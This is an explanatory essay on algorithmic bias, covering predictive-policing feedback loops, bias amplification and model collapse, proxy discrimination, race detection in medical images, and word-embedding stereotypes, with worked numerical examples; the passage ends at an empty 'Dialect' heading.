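PredPol, a program that police in Los Angeles and other American cities have used, forecasts where crime will occur. It borrows its method from the study of earthquake aftershocks, so each recorded crime raises the forecast for that area and the effect fades with time. It does not use data on race. For their article *To predict and serve?* (2016), the statistician Kristian Lum and the political scientist William Isaac ran PredPol's algorithm on Oakland's records of drug crime. They compared the areas it selected with an estimate, based on public health data, of where drug users lived. Estimated drug use was spread much more widely than recorded drug crime. According to The Markup (2021),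 a news organisation that also analysed PredPol, the algorithm would have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods. When Lum and Isaac added the extra crimes that officers would find there, the algorithm sent officers back to the same places even more often.

The study used none of the forecasts that PredPol had given to police forces. Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* reported that the company also objected that it does not forecast drug crimes, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. This is a good reason not to read the Oakland map as a description of what PredPol did in any city. It is a weaker answer to the concern about feedback loops, because patrols would make the data unrepresentative even if the starting records were fair, as *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), from the researchers'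 organisation, HRDAG, points out.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) worked out why in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. They imagine one officer, two districts and an urn of coloured balls, one for each recorded crime. Every morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the district of that colour. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

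Suppose the urn starts with 60 balls for district A and 40 for district B, and a patrol has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in either. The officer goes to A 60% of the time and finds 60% of the new crimes there, so new balls are added in the same ratio. On average the split stays at 60/40 forever, although the correct split is 50/50. A single run can drift up or down before it settles, and how far depends only on the balls at the start. With 60 and 40 balls, A usually ends with between 50% and 70% of the patrols. With 6 and 4, chance matters more, and A could easily end with 35% or 85%.

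If one district really has slightly more crime, its share of the patrols keeps growing toward 100%. Suppose the urn starts evenly split, and patrols discover crime 10% of the time in A and 11% in B. In proportion to its crime, B should get 11/21 of the patrols, or 52.4%. At first, 52.4% of the new balls do belong to B. But once B's share of the patrols rises to that level, the officer finds more crime there because of both the higher rate and the extra visits, and B's share of the new balls rises to 54.8%. That draws more patrols to B, and the cycle continues.

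The proof describes the eventual outcome, which takes a long time to reach when crime rates are this similar. An urn that starts with 50 balls of each colour will typically hold about 150,000 balls before B has twice as many as A. The loop runs faster when the districts' crime rates differ more, or when the software discards old records so that each new one counts for more.

Ensign and colleagues' fix is to discount discovered crimes more heavily in places where police go more often. If A gets 60% of patrols, the software keeps each crime discovered in A with a probability of 40%, and each one discovered in B with a probability of 60%. The table shows what happens over 1,000 patrols.

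| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Patrols | 600 | 400 |
| Crimes found, if the rate is 10% in both | 60 | 40 |
| Crimes kept | 24 | 24 |
| Crimes found, if the rates are 10% and 11% | 60 | 44 |
| Crimes kept | 24 | 26.4 |

In both cases the remaining crimes are in proportion to the true rates, and over time they outweigh the lopsided starting data. Instead of discarding records, the software can keep them all and divide each by its district's share of patrols. Statisticians make the same correction when they survey some people more often than others.

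The researchers tried both versions of the urn on Lum and Isaac's data. The two Oakland districts with the most drug records had 609 and 379, and a third district had 7. Health data implied 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36 incidents of drug use a day in the same three districts, so the third had almost two-thirds as much drug use as the first but about 1% as many records. In a correct split between the top two districts, the first would get 56.7% of patrols. With the ordinary urn, which in this test also lost old balls at random, the first district ended up with every patrol. With the repair, its share settled near the correct one. Forecasts from PredPol's own algorithm swung widely from one simulated year to the next, and the repair brought them close to the right ratio, though they remained noisy.

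Police also learn of crimes from residents, who report them whether or not a patrol is near. This weakens the loop a good deal. If reports are accurate and count as much as discoveries, Ensign and colleagues' formula puts the first Oakland district at about 60% of patrols, instead of 100%. But reports may not be accurate. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues. That study found that software trained on victims' reports picked fewer hotspots in districts where victims seldom call the police, whatever the actual level of crime. Those districts would get too little protection. The urn repair does not help there, because it assumes that reports and discoveries follow the true crime rates.

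Semsar and colleagues also ask whether the software is worse than the practice it replaced. They simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and compared PredPol with ordinary "hot spots" policing, in which analysts map where past crimes cluster and send officers there. Both methods created feedback loops. PredPol had the highest average accuracy in 87.5% of the scenarios and the smallest racial gap in police presence in 62.5%. But its patrols became less evenly spread across neighbourhoods in every scenario. Its bias also usually grew faster, so a longer simulation might have favoured hot spots policing.

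The direction of the bias depended on which crime records PredPol was trained on. With records of aggravated assaults, it shifted patrols towards Black neighbourhoods, but with records of all types of crime, it mostly shifted them towards White ones. The Oakland result therefore may not hold in other cities or for other types of crime.

A randomised trial in Los Angeles compared days when an algorithm chose the patrol areas with days when human analysts did, and found no significant racial difference in arrests between the two. Semsar and colleagues observe that the trial did not measure where patrols concentrate after long use, which is where a feedback loop would appear. It also compared the algorithm with analysts who may have had the same bias.

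### Amplification

A model can exaggerate a pattern in its data even without a feedback loop. Suppose that 67% of the pictures of people cooking in a training set show women, and that some new pictures are too blurred to show who is at the stove. A model that always answers "woman" will be right 67% of the time. One that answers "woman" at random in 67% of cases and "man" in the rest will be right only 0.67² + 0.33² = 56% of the time. A model optimized for accuracy will answer "woman" every time, so a two-to-one imbalance in the data becomes 100% in the output. This can happen even when the model's estimate of the probability, 67%, is correct, because the exaggeration comes from turning that probability into a single answer.

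Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) made the first well-known measurement of this amplification in *Men Also Like Shopping*. Men were 33% of the people cooking in their training pictures, but only 16% in the model's answers for new pictures of the same kind. The model still identified some cooks as men because most pictures contain clues to the person's gender. Across 212 activities, the imbalance between men and women grew by an average of 5 percentage points, and by 7.2 for activities that were already very unequal. Amplification appeared in 45.75% of the activities. Zhao and colleagues then required the model's answers, taken together, to stay close to the proportions in the training data. This removed about 40% of the average amplification with almost no loss of accuracy, but the share of men among the cooks rose only to 20%.

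*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) showed that the 2017 measure of bias amplification did not account for how common each group was in the data. The measure also combined different errors, such as guessing a person's sex from the activity and guessing the activity from the person's sex. The paper proposed a new measure that separates the two.

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, measured bias amplification in an experiment where they could set the bias themselves. They divided pictures of clothes, animals and other objects into two arbitrary classes, and created two "groups" by inverting the colours of some pictures. By inverting more pictures in one class than in the other, they made the group a partial clue to the class. The models consistently exaggerated this link, except when there was no link to amplify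 or the link was already perfect.

Amplification occurred mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the class. The model then learns to recognise the group first and relies on it to predict the class, which it has little need to do when the class itself is easy to recognise. Model size also affected amplification. Very small models relied on the group because they could learn little else, and very large ones used it to become more confident. Amplification also changed during training and with the amount of data. The setting that minimised it was close to, but not the same as, the one that gave the best accuracy, so a developer may have to give up a little accuracy to minimise amplification.

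Scarce data can amplify bias in another way. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) reports that with few examples, the usual training method gives too much weight to weakly predictive features, and many weak features that lean the same way add up to a strong bias. Removing some of them reduced the bias without making the models less accurate. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) found that changing the settings an image generator uses to produce pictures can raise or lower its bias without retraining.

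Most of this evidence comes from image models. Language models are trained in several stages, and *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) notes that researchers still lack studies measuring how an imbalance in the data turns into bias across all the stages.

### People who learn from a biased model

People may change their own answers after seeing a model's. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested this in experiments with 1,401 participants.

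In the first, 50 people looked at groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image model trained on these 5,000 judgments answered "more sad" 65% of the time.

To find out why the model exaggerated, they trained it again on other labels. When they took correct labels and switched 3% of them towards "sad", the model's bias was also 3%. When they used random labels with the same 3% lean, the model answered "more sad" for every group of faces. The faces gave no clue to the random labels, just as the blurred picture gave no clue in the example of the cook.

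A new set of 50 people then did the task. On their own, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Next they judged 300 groups of faces, and after each judgment they saw the model's answer and could change theirs. Their initial answer for each group, before they saw the model's, was "more sad" 50.7% of the time in the first block of trials and 61.4% in the last. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no such increase.

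The model's answers were more biased than the human partners' answers, and participants gave more weight to a partner they believed to be a machine. They changed their minds in 33% of disagreements with the model and 11% of disagreements with a person. When the researchers told participants that the model was a person, the drift was smaller but did not disappear.

Another experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator that produced White men 85% of the time when asked for photographs of a financial manager. Participants chose which of six faces, of different races and sexes, was most likely to be a financial manager. They picked the White man 32.4% of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38.2% afterwards. In a control group, which saw abstract patterns instead, the figure fell from 28.4% to 27.3%.

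The same process can improve people's judgment. In a task about moving dots, participants who worked with an accurate algorithm became more accurate. Their improvement was as large as the bias that participants picked up from a biased algorithm. Those who worked with the biased algorithm underestimated how much it had influenced them.

The sessions were short, and Glickman and Sharot don't know how long the effects last. They also didn't complete the loop by training a new model on the judgments of the people who had drifted. The experiments establish that bias passes from people to model and from model to people, but any estimate of how far it would grow over many rounds is an inference.

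### Models trained on other models' output

Models produce much new text and many new pictures on the internet, and developers also generate training data on purpose. Whether training on this material makes a bias grow depends partly on how the model generates it. If a model shows women in 67% of its cooking pictures, as in its training data, adding those pictures to the next training set leaves that share unchanged on average. If it shows women every time, each batch makes the next training set more unequal. A more formal analysis in *Data Feedback Loops* also finds that amplification depends closely on whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data.

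Even a system that copies proportions faithfully can lose small groups by chance. A dialect that makes up 1% of a collection has a 37% probability of being absent from a random sample of 100 texts. If it is absent, a model trained only on that sample cannot recover it. Researchers call the gradual loss of rare cases over many rounds of training "model collapse". *Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) linked training on earlier models' outputs to losses in accuracy, fairness and the representation of minorities.

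Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) report the most direct recent test on a language model in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 short biographies written by people, with equal numbers from 28 professions. They then had the model write new biographies and trained it on them, repeating this for five rounds. In one version, the model completed biographies whose opening words came from a human text. In the other, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three human examples.

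After each round, the researchers gave the model real biographies and asked it to choose between two similar professions, such as nurse and physician. They measured the gender gap by comparing how often it was right about men and about women in the same profession, giving more weight to larger differences. They also tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores about 25%.

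| Round | Gender gap, human openings | MMLU | Gender gap, human examples | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human text only) | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0 | 16.4 | 40.6 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5 | 18.8 | 38.8 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5 | 15.6 | 29.2 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8 | 13.9 | 26.9 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1 | 13.5 | 24.6 |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness worsens before the usual signs of collapse appear. The first round supports this conclusion, since the gap grew in both versions while the knowledge score barely moved in one and fell only slightly in the other. The evidence from later rounds is less clear. With human openings, the gap grew most in round four, when the model had already lost much of its general knowledge. With human examples, the gap returned almost to its original size, but this was hardly a recovery, because by then the model was doing no better than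 guessing on MMLU.

The model also became steadily better at predicting its training text, but this may be because the text in each round was largely its own and so easier to predict. A developer who watched only that measure might be wrongly reassured. In a gentler version of the experiment, each round started again from the model trained on human text. With human openings, the gap peaked at 18.3 instead of 20.4, but with human examples it ended at 18.9, higher than in the harsher version. These results come from one small model and one collection of English biographies, and larger models may behave differently.

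Collapse is not inevitable. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), earlier research shows that stability depends on how good the first model is, how much real data developers keep, and whether new data replace the old or add to them. *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) acknowledges that the most dramatic failures often come from unrealistic experiments that discard all the old data. It warns, however, that a modest amount of generated text can swamp low-resource languages, dialects and marginalised viewpoints because they are already rare in the data.

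Filtering the generated data is a common precaution, but it can worsen the loss of rare cases. A hospital might keep only the artificial records that resemble those of its own patients. If few of those patients have a certain condition, the filter will discard good examples of it. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, prove that filtering against such an incomplete reference speeds up the loss of variety. They reduced the loss by building a shared reference from several institutions without requiring them to exchange raw data.

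Counting a group's examples is not a reliable check either. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) describes how the number of examples in a rare category can stay level or rise while its typical members vanish, because distorted examples of the majority get classified as part of it. In the paper's illustration, the rare category starts as 5% of a training set of 128 examples, or about six. After several rounds of recursive training, there might still be six, but none that looks like the original group.

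## How protected attributes return through other data

Many organisations try to prevent discrimination by deleting race, sex and similar columns before they train a model, an approach researchers call *fairness through unawareness*. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, gives the example of Schufa, Germany's largest credit bureau, which leaves gender out of its scores. The hospital software that underestimated Black patients' needs did not use race either. Deleting a column from a detailed file usually doesn't remove the information, because other columns contain it too. Computer scientists call this duplication *redundant encoding*.

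### Ten weak clues

A first name, a postcode or a dialect can suggest a person's race by itself. Less obvious features can do the same in combination. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and a lender records ten yes-or-no features for each applicant, such as whether they have a certain kind of phone contract. Each feature applies to 60% of group A and 40% of group B, so it is 1.5 times as common in A. If an applicant has one of these features, the chance that they belong to A rises from 50% to only 60%.

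If the features are independent within each group, their effects multiply. The odds start at 1 to 1, and for an applicant who has all ten they become

1 × 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 to 1,

which is a probability of 58/59, or 98%.

Only about 0.6% of group A has all ten features. For an applicant with seven of them and without the other three, the odds of being in group A are 1.5⁷ ÷ 1.5³, or about 5 to 1. Across all applicants, the best guess from ten such features is right 73% of the time, and with 100 features it is right 98% of the time. Real features overlap, so accuracy rises more slowly as features are added. If all ten were different records of the same fact, the odds would stay at 1.5 to 1.

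The model can use information about group membership without identifying anyone's group. If members of A default more often for reasons the file doesn't capture, training lowers the model's average error by putting a little weight on each of the ten features, which together supply much of the information that was in the deleted column. Weighting the features this way doesn't lower the error if group membership adds nothing to the prediction, however easily someone could guess the group from the file.

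### Stand-ins, mixed cases and the products of discrimination

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, use this difference to define proxy discrimination. It occurs when a neutral-looking rule disadvantages a protected group and is useful at least partly because it does so. They imagine a life insurer that uses a model that sets higher premiums for members of a Facebook group campaigning for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. People from affected families are more likely to join, so membership gives the insurer information about an applicant's genes.

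Their test is to see whether membership still predicts claims once the model also knows who carries the variant. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Carriers of the variant | 500 | 100 |
| **Applicants who claim** | **25%** | **13%** |
| Carriers who claim | 40% | 40% |
| Non-carriers who claim | 10% | 10% |

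Members have almost twice the claim rate of non-members, but membership makes no difference among carriers or among non-carriers, so it is useful to the insurer only because it reveals the gene.

The same model also charges Black applicants more, since they are more likely to be in the group. Prince and Schwarcz think this would probably not be proxy discrimination by race. Membership would predict claims just as well if the model had data on everyone's race, so the racial disparity is a side effect of using membership as a proxy for the gene, though it could still be disparate impact.

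Other features reveal a protected attribute but also help predict the outcome independently of it. For example, sudden braking might be more common among young men than young women, which would make it a clue to a driver's sex. But if both men and women who brake hard have more accidents than others of their sex, braking data still helps a car insurer predict accidents when it already knows the driver's sex.

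More data can reduce some proxy discrimination. Prince and Schwarcz describe an employer that needs tall workers but has no record of height. Its model may use applicants' Netflix viewing to infer their sex, and sex to infer their height. If the employer records height, the model no longer needs to infer it from sex. More data doesn't solve the problem with the gene for Huntington's disease, because the gene causes the illness and no other data can replace it. A model without the genetic test result will infer it from family history or visits to a support group's website, and more data will provide more proxies for it.

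A feature can also be a product of past discrimination, such as postcode in places where housing is segregated. Postcode still predicts repayment among applicants of the same race, so the insurer's test would not reveal the problem. Even a direct measurement can have this problem. Prince and Schwarcz expect devices that record how people drive to reduce insurers' reliance on sex. But Kassam and Marino (2022), in *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination*, relay the writer Cathy O'Neil's objection that someone with a badly paid job and a chaotic schedule may have to drive through dangerous neighbourhoods, and that a device that tracks location will raise that person's premium.

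### Race in X-rays

A lender can check the column names in its data for any that might reveal race, but medical images have no column names to check. Radiologists generally believed that they could not tell a patient's race from an image. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from the images alone.

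The area under the curve, or AUC, measures how well the models identified patients' race. It is the probability that a model gives a higher score for, say, "Black" to a randomly chosen Black patient than to a randomly chosen patient who is not Black. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The models reached 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. The X-ray and CT figures include tests on images from hospitals outside the training data.

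The researchers then looked for an ordinary explanation.

| Possible explanation | Check | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body build | Predict race from body mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Disease | Predict race from diagnoses alone | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Breast tissue | Predict race from breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Several of these at once | Predict race from age, sex, disease and build | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| Bone density | Remove the brightest detail from the X-rays | 0.95 to 0.96 (Black patients) |

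The first four explanations did little better than chance, and removing the fifth hardly affected the results. The models also worked about equally well in every age group, in both sexes and in patients with no disease. They still worked when all the images came from one hospital or one type of equipment.

The information about race was spread across the image. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, reports that blacking out any one ninth of a chest X-ray left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91. Most ninths were also informative alone, and those in the top row gave AUCs of 0.87 or 0.88. Models kept much of their accuracy on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

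Researchers still disagree about what the models detect. According to *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026), earlier research found that race can be identified from the number of pixels of each shade of grey, without any information about shapes. *RadDiff* (2026), which used software to describe the differences between sets of X-rays in words, attributes most of the models' success to factors other than biology. Gichoya and colleagues' checks on hospitals and equipment limit what those factors could be.

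*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested radiologists, which the 2022 study had not done. Three radiologists, each with over ten years' experience, examined 480 chest X-rays and identified patients' race only slightly better than chance. A model that had never been given patients' race during its main training contained enough information to identify Black patients with an AUC of 0.78. The radiologists had no practice at the task, so the result doesn't prove that nobody could learn it.

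### Do diagnostic models use the signal?

Banerjee and colleagues concluded that models trained only to detect disease probably use cues to race in their diagnoses. Training a model to detect race isn't enough to show this, because a model that can learn to detect race may not use it when trained to find disease. They took a model trained only to detect disease, replaced its last layer and trained only the new layer to predict race. The resulting model reached an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients.

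*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) shows why being able to recover race from a model doesn't prove that the model uses it. A network describes each image with many numbers, which its last layer weights to make a prediction. Suppose a network describes each of a set of coloured shapes with two numbers. One weighting of them may separate blue from orange, and a different weighting may separate circles from crosses, even if colour and shape are unrelated. Finding that shape can be recovered from the numbers therefore doesn't show whether a model that sorts by colour uses shape. Failing to recover race, however, would show that a model doesn't use it. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods* adds that earlier work found race about as easy to recover from diagnostic models as from a network trained on everyday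 photographs, which suggests that learning to diagnose added little racial information.

Glocker and colleagues also found that, on X-rays from a Boston hospital, a model wrongly marked 25% of Black patients who had a medical finding as having none, compared with 19% of white patients. When they rebalanced the test patients by race, age and rate of disease, the figures became 21% and 20%, so most of the gap had come from the mix of patients in the test. But for fluid around the lungs, the model still missed 20% of cases in Black patients and 15% in white patients after rebalancing.

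Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared thousands of models in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. The more easily age, sex or race could be read from a model, the larger its gaps in error rates between groups tended to be, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 in the pairings they highlight. This is the best evidence that diagnostic models use these attributes as a shortcut, though something else about a model could make the attributes easier to read and also widen the gaps. The most recent large comparison, *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), covers 117 chest X-ray models and attributes the differences to using one decision threshold for everyone. If that is right, a model can rank patients equally well within each group and still miss more cases in one of them, as the college with one cut-off did.

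So diagnostic models have access to information about race, and some make more mistakes about Black patients, but the link between these two facts is only partly established. Relying on unawareness already poses a practical problem, because Banerjee and colleagues could hide race only by degrading the images until they would be useless for diagnosis. A doctor looking at the same X-ray could not tell that a model was failing Black patients in particular, so to find out, the hospital has to compare the model's errors with its records of patients' race.

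### What makes a feature a proxy

If a hiring model marks down graduates of five women's colleges, whether it has used applicants' sex depends on what counts as a proxy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out four accounts of when a feature is a proxy, and they lead to different answers in this case.

On one account, whether a feature is a proxy depends on how closely it matches the attribute. Almost every graduate of these colleges is a woman, but most women studied elsewhere. The US Supreme Court considered a similar mismatch in a 1979 case about Massachusetts giving veterans priority for government jobs. Nearly all veterans were men, but the people without priority included many men as well as women, and the Court declined to treat veteran status as a proxy for sex. Anyone who accepts this account must also decide how close a match is too close. *Proxy Discrimination After Students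 For Fair Admissions* proposes that lawmakers gradually set caps on a variable's "proxy power". A cap on each variable separately would allow all ten of the lender's weak clues.

On another account, a feature stands in for an attribute if it is useful because of that attribute. If the colleges teach computing well, and their graduates scored badly only because the company's women did, the college stands in for sex. If the feature must be useful *only* because of the attribute, postcode doesn't count, which is the encyclopedia's objection to that version. Prince and Schwarcz require the attribute to explain the feature's usefulness only "in part", so their version can include postcode, but they then need a way to decide how large a part is enough.

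Hellman counts a feature as a proxy if past discrimination explains why it picks out the people it does, as with postcode. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argues that a proxy need not correlate with the protected attribute at all.

Finally, a feature might count as a proxy only if someone chose it in order to select people by the attribute. This definition covers a lender who deliberately uses postcodes to disguise discrimination. Intent was also another reason for the Court's decision, since nobody had shown that Massachusetts meant to exclude women. But the definition covers very little of what models do, because usually nobody chose the proxy. It also raises the question of whether a well-meaning university is using race if it favours poor neighbourhoods in order to admit more Black students.

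Hu (2024), in *What is “Race” in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?*, argues that a race is a social position made up of patterns of income, housing and schooling, in which people are placed because of certain physical traits. With this "thick constructivist" account, Hu rejects an assumption behind much of this debate, that race is separate from its effects on income, housing and schooling. On this view, a lender that acts on these patterns is acting on race itself rather than on a proxy for it.

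This view explains why deleting the race column can seem irrelevant. It also makes the insurer's test hard to apply to race, because nobody can hold race fixed while varying the things that constitute it. But deciding which patterns make up the social position is difficult. If differences in wealth do, a lender that considers savings may be acting on race every time, and disparate impact becomes harder to distinguish from disparate treatment. If only some patterns count, the theory must include a way to choose them. Shades of grey in an X-ray are hard to classify, since they can reveal race but play no obvious part in anyone's social position.

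Kassam and Marino think it is more important to ask how a system affects existing racial inequality. They would judge a hiring model by whether its use widens or narrows that inequality, so no one would have to settle whether college or postcode is a proxy for race. But someone would have to predict the system's social effects, which is harder than inspecting its inputs.

### Using the attribute to repair the model

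When deleting a protected attribute doesn't remove its influence, an organisation can keep the attribute and use it instead. The simplest use is an audit that compares the model's errors between groups without giving the model the attribute.

Another use is to remove a proxy's influence during training. Prince and Schwarcz recommend statistical models that isolate the predictive power of the permitted features. In the insurance example, the insurer would train a model on both gene status and Facebook membership, and the model would give all the weight to the gene and none to membership. When setting prices, the insurer would then enter the same gene value for everyone, so that nobody paid more for carrying the variant or for joining the group. The same method would remove the part of postcode's weight that came from race and keep the part that came from wealth.

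An organisation can also let the attribute affect individual decisions. Suppose a group of people with identical credit files contains equal numbers of women and men, and 8% of the women and 12% of the men default. A model without data on sex gives everyone in the group a 10% risk of default. A lender that accepts risks of up to 9% will refuse them all, but would accept the women if the model included sex. Hinsch describes the real evidence on sex and credit as inconclusive, but thinks that including gender could improve women's ratings.

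The same method would make things worse for a woman in a field where women leave their jobs earlier on average. Hinsch imagines her telling an employer, "Don't judge me by my group!" She may not plan to leave, but her sex would count against her even if the model knew everything else in her file. A reliable man with the credit file above could make the same complaint. This objection applies to using the attribute in decisions about individuals and is much weaker against using it in an audit.

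Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, notes that American courts examine the use of race more strictly than the use of gender, so a bias correction that is lawful for one may be unlawful for the other. She also warns that labels for different attributes are unreliable in different ways. Age changes predictably, unlike gender, and people may report their race differently in different settings. Datasets with only two gender categories leave out non-binary people, and those with only Black and white as racial categories leave out many more people.

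Corrections that make a model fairer at one hospital may also be unreliable at others. In their 2024 study, Yang and colleagues tested methods that used group labels to correct chest X-ray models. On data from the same source, several methods nearly closed the gaps in error rates with little loss of overall accuracy, though the models' probabilities often became less well calibrated across groups. But in 5 of 16 combinations of disease and attribute, models that were fairer on the original data tended to be less fair on data from other hospitals. The models that did best on the new data often contained less demographic information. Training on altered copies of the images is one way to reduce that information, and *Drop the shortcuts* reports that it can improve fairness and make race harder to detect.

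### Telling a hidden proxy from a group with no name

When a model gives lower scores to people who share an unusual combination of features, the combination might be a proxy for a protected group, or it might define an algorithmic group with no protected counterpart. The insurer's test can help distinguish these cases. An auditor adds protected attributes to the records, checks whether the people with lower scores differ from everyone else in those attributes, and then checks whether the combination still predicts the outcome among people with the same protected attributes.

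| Do they differ in protected attributes? | Does the combination still predict the outcome? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | A hidden proxy |
| Yes | Yes | A mixed case, like postcode |
| No | Yes | A real pattern with no protected counterpart |
| No | No | An accident of the training data, also with no protected counterpart |

The auditor has to test the features together, because each one alone may be as weak a clue as each of the lender's ten. This test doesn't determine whether the law protects the people who are marked down.

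Errors in records of a protected attribute can make a proxy look like a legitimate predictor. Suppose the insurer's records of gene status are wrong for 20% of applicants. Among those recorded as carriers, 34% of members and 19% of non-members now make claims, because a larger share of the non-members were recorded as carriers by mistake. Membership seems to predict claims independently of the gene, but it still predicts them only because members are more likely to carry it.

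A faulty label can have the same effect. If police patrol one neighbourhood heavily, living there predicts arrest among Black and white residents alike, and the test will make the neighbourhood look like a real predictor of crime. An auditor may also have thousands of records of women and of Black applicants, but too few of Black women over 60 to see any pattern. If the auditor responds by testing hundreds of combinations, some will match a protected group by chance.

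The test also can't detect attributes that nobody recorded. A group of applicants who look like a random mix by race, sex and age may nearly all have the same undisclosed disability.

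## How language models learn stereotypes from text

A lender can at least delete the column that records race, but a large language model learns from enormous collections of text, where clues to people's race, sex and age lie in names, pronouns, job titles and spelling. Developers first train the model to predict the next word, so it learns which words tend to go together, including words about people. They then usually train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. This later training has changed models' explicit statements about groups more than their underlying associations.

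### From the next word to an expectation about a person

Suppose a collection of text contains the words "The nurse picked up" 100 times, followed by "her" 90 times and "his" 10 times. Each time, the model outputs a probability, q, that the next word is "her". The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, so the average penalty is

−(0.9 × ln q + 0.1 × ln(1 − q)).

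If 90% of the nurses in the training text are women, and q is the probability the model gives to a nurse being a woman, its average loss is 0.69 when q is 0.5, 0.33 when q is 0.9 and 0.47 when q is 0.99. The loss is lowest at 0.9, so training pushes the model towards the proportion in the text. If a program then always prints the most likely word, it will describe every nurse as a woman, as in the earlier example of the blurred cooks.

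A language model can learn to associate nurses with women even if nothing in its training text states that nurses are women. It can also apply such associations to new sentences, because it represents each word as a list of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers. If a first name appears mostly in crime reports, the model can associate that name with crime in a sentence about a job applicant, even if the training text mentions no applicant with that name.

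A model can also learn an association from a text that doesn't endorse it. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan described early research on this subject in a Princeton CITP blog post, *Language necessarily contains human biases*. One reader commented that a text complaining about the link between men and programming would probably strengthen that link in a model trained on it.

### The word-association test

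*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people sort words when two categories share a key. Most people sort faster when "flower" shares a key with "pleasant" than when "insect" does.

Caliskan and colleagues measured distances between words instead of reaction times. They used a ready-made version of GloVe, a program that gives each word 300 numbers based on the words that appear near it. This version was trained on 840 billion words of web text. Each word's numbers can be treated as an arrow, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how similar the words are. The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

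The test needs two sets of target words, X and Y, such as male and female names, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as words for career and family. For each name, w, the association is

s(w) = average of cos(w, a) over all a in A − average of cos(w, b) over all b in B.

A positive value means that the name is closer to the career words. The effect size compares the two sets of names:

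d = (average s in X − average s in Y) ÷ standard deviation of s across X and Y together.

Suppose male names have an average similarity of 0.30 to career words and 0.20 to family words, so their s is 0.10. Female names average 0.20 and 0.25, so their s is −0.05. The difference between the two s values is 0.15. If the standard deviation is 0.10, d is 0.15 ÷ 0.10 = 1.5. With sets of equal size, d cannot exceed 2. To check whether chance could explain a result, the researchers calculated how often randomly dividing the same names into two sets would produce as large a difference.

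They found every human bias they tested for. The effect size was 1.50 for flowers being closer than insects to pleasant words, 1.41 for European American names being closer than African American names to pleasant words, and 1.81 for male names being more closely tied than female names to career words rather than family words. They also tested names from an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. White-sounding names brought 50% more invitations to interview than Black-sounding names. The white-sounding names were also closer to pleasant words in the web text.

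The same numbers contained accurate information about the world. Across 50 occupations, the association between a job's name and female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of American workers in that job who were women. Narayanan pointed out in his post that algorithms have no good way to tell such facts from prejudices. He argued against removing the associations, because that would damage the model's representation of meaning, and recommended controlling how a system acts on them instead. Another computer scientist, Hal Daumé, objected in the comments that "nurse" may be correlated with women without that being part of its meaning. Joanna Bryson, one of the paper's authors, replied that a word's meaning is exactly the expectations people have about its use.

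The test also has technical limits, one of which is that it measures only relative associations. Young people's names came out as more pleasant than old people's, with an effect size of 1.21, although both sets were closer to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the test systematically overestimates bias. A correlation of 0.90 shows that jobs rank in much the same order in the text as in the labour market, but not that the differences between them are the same size.

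### Dialect

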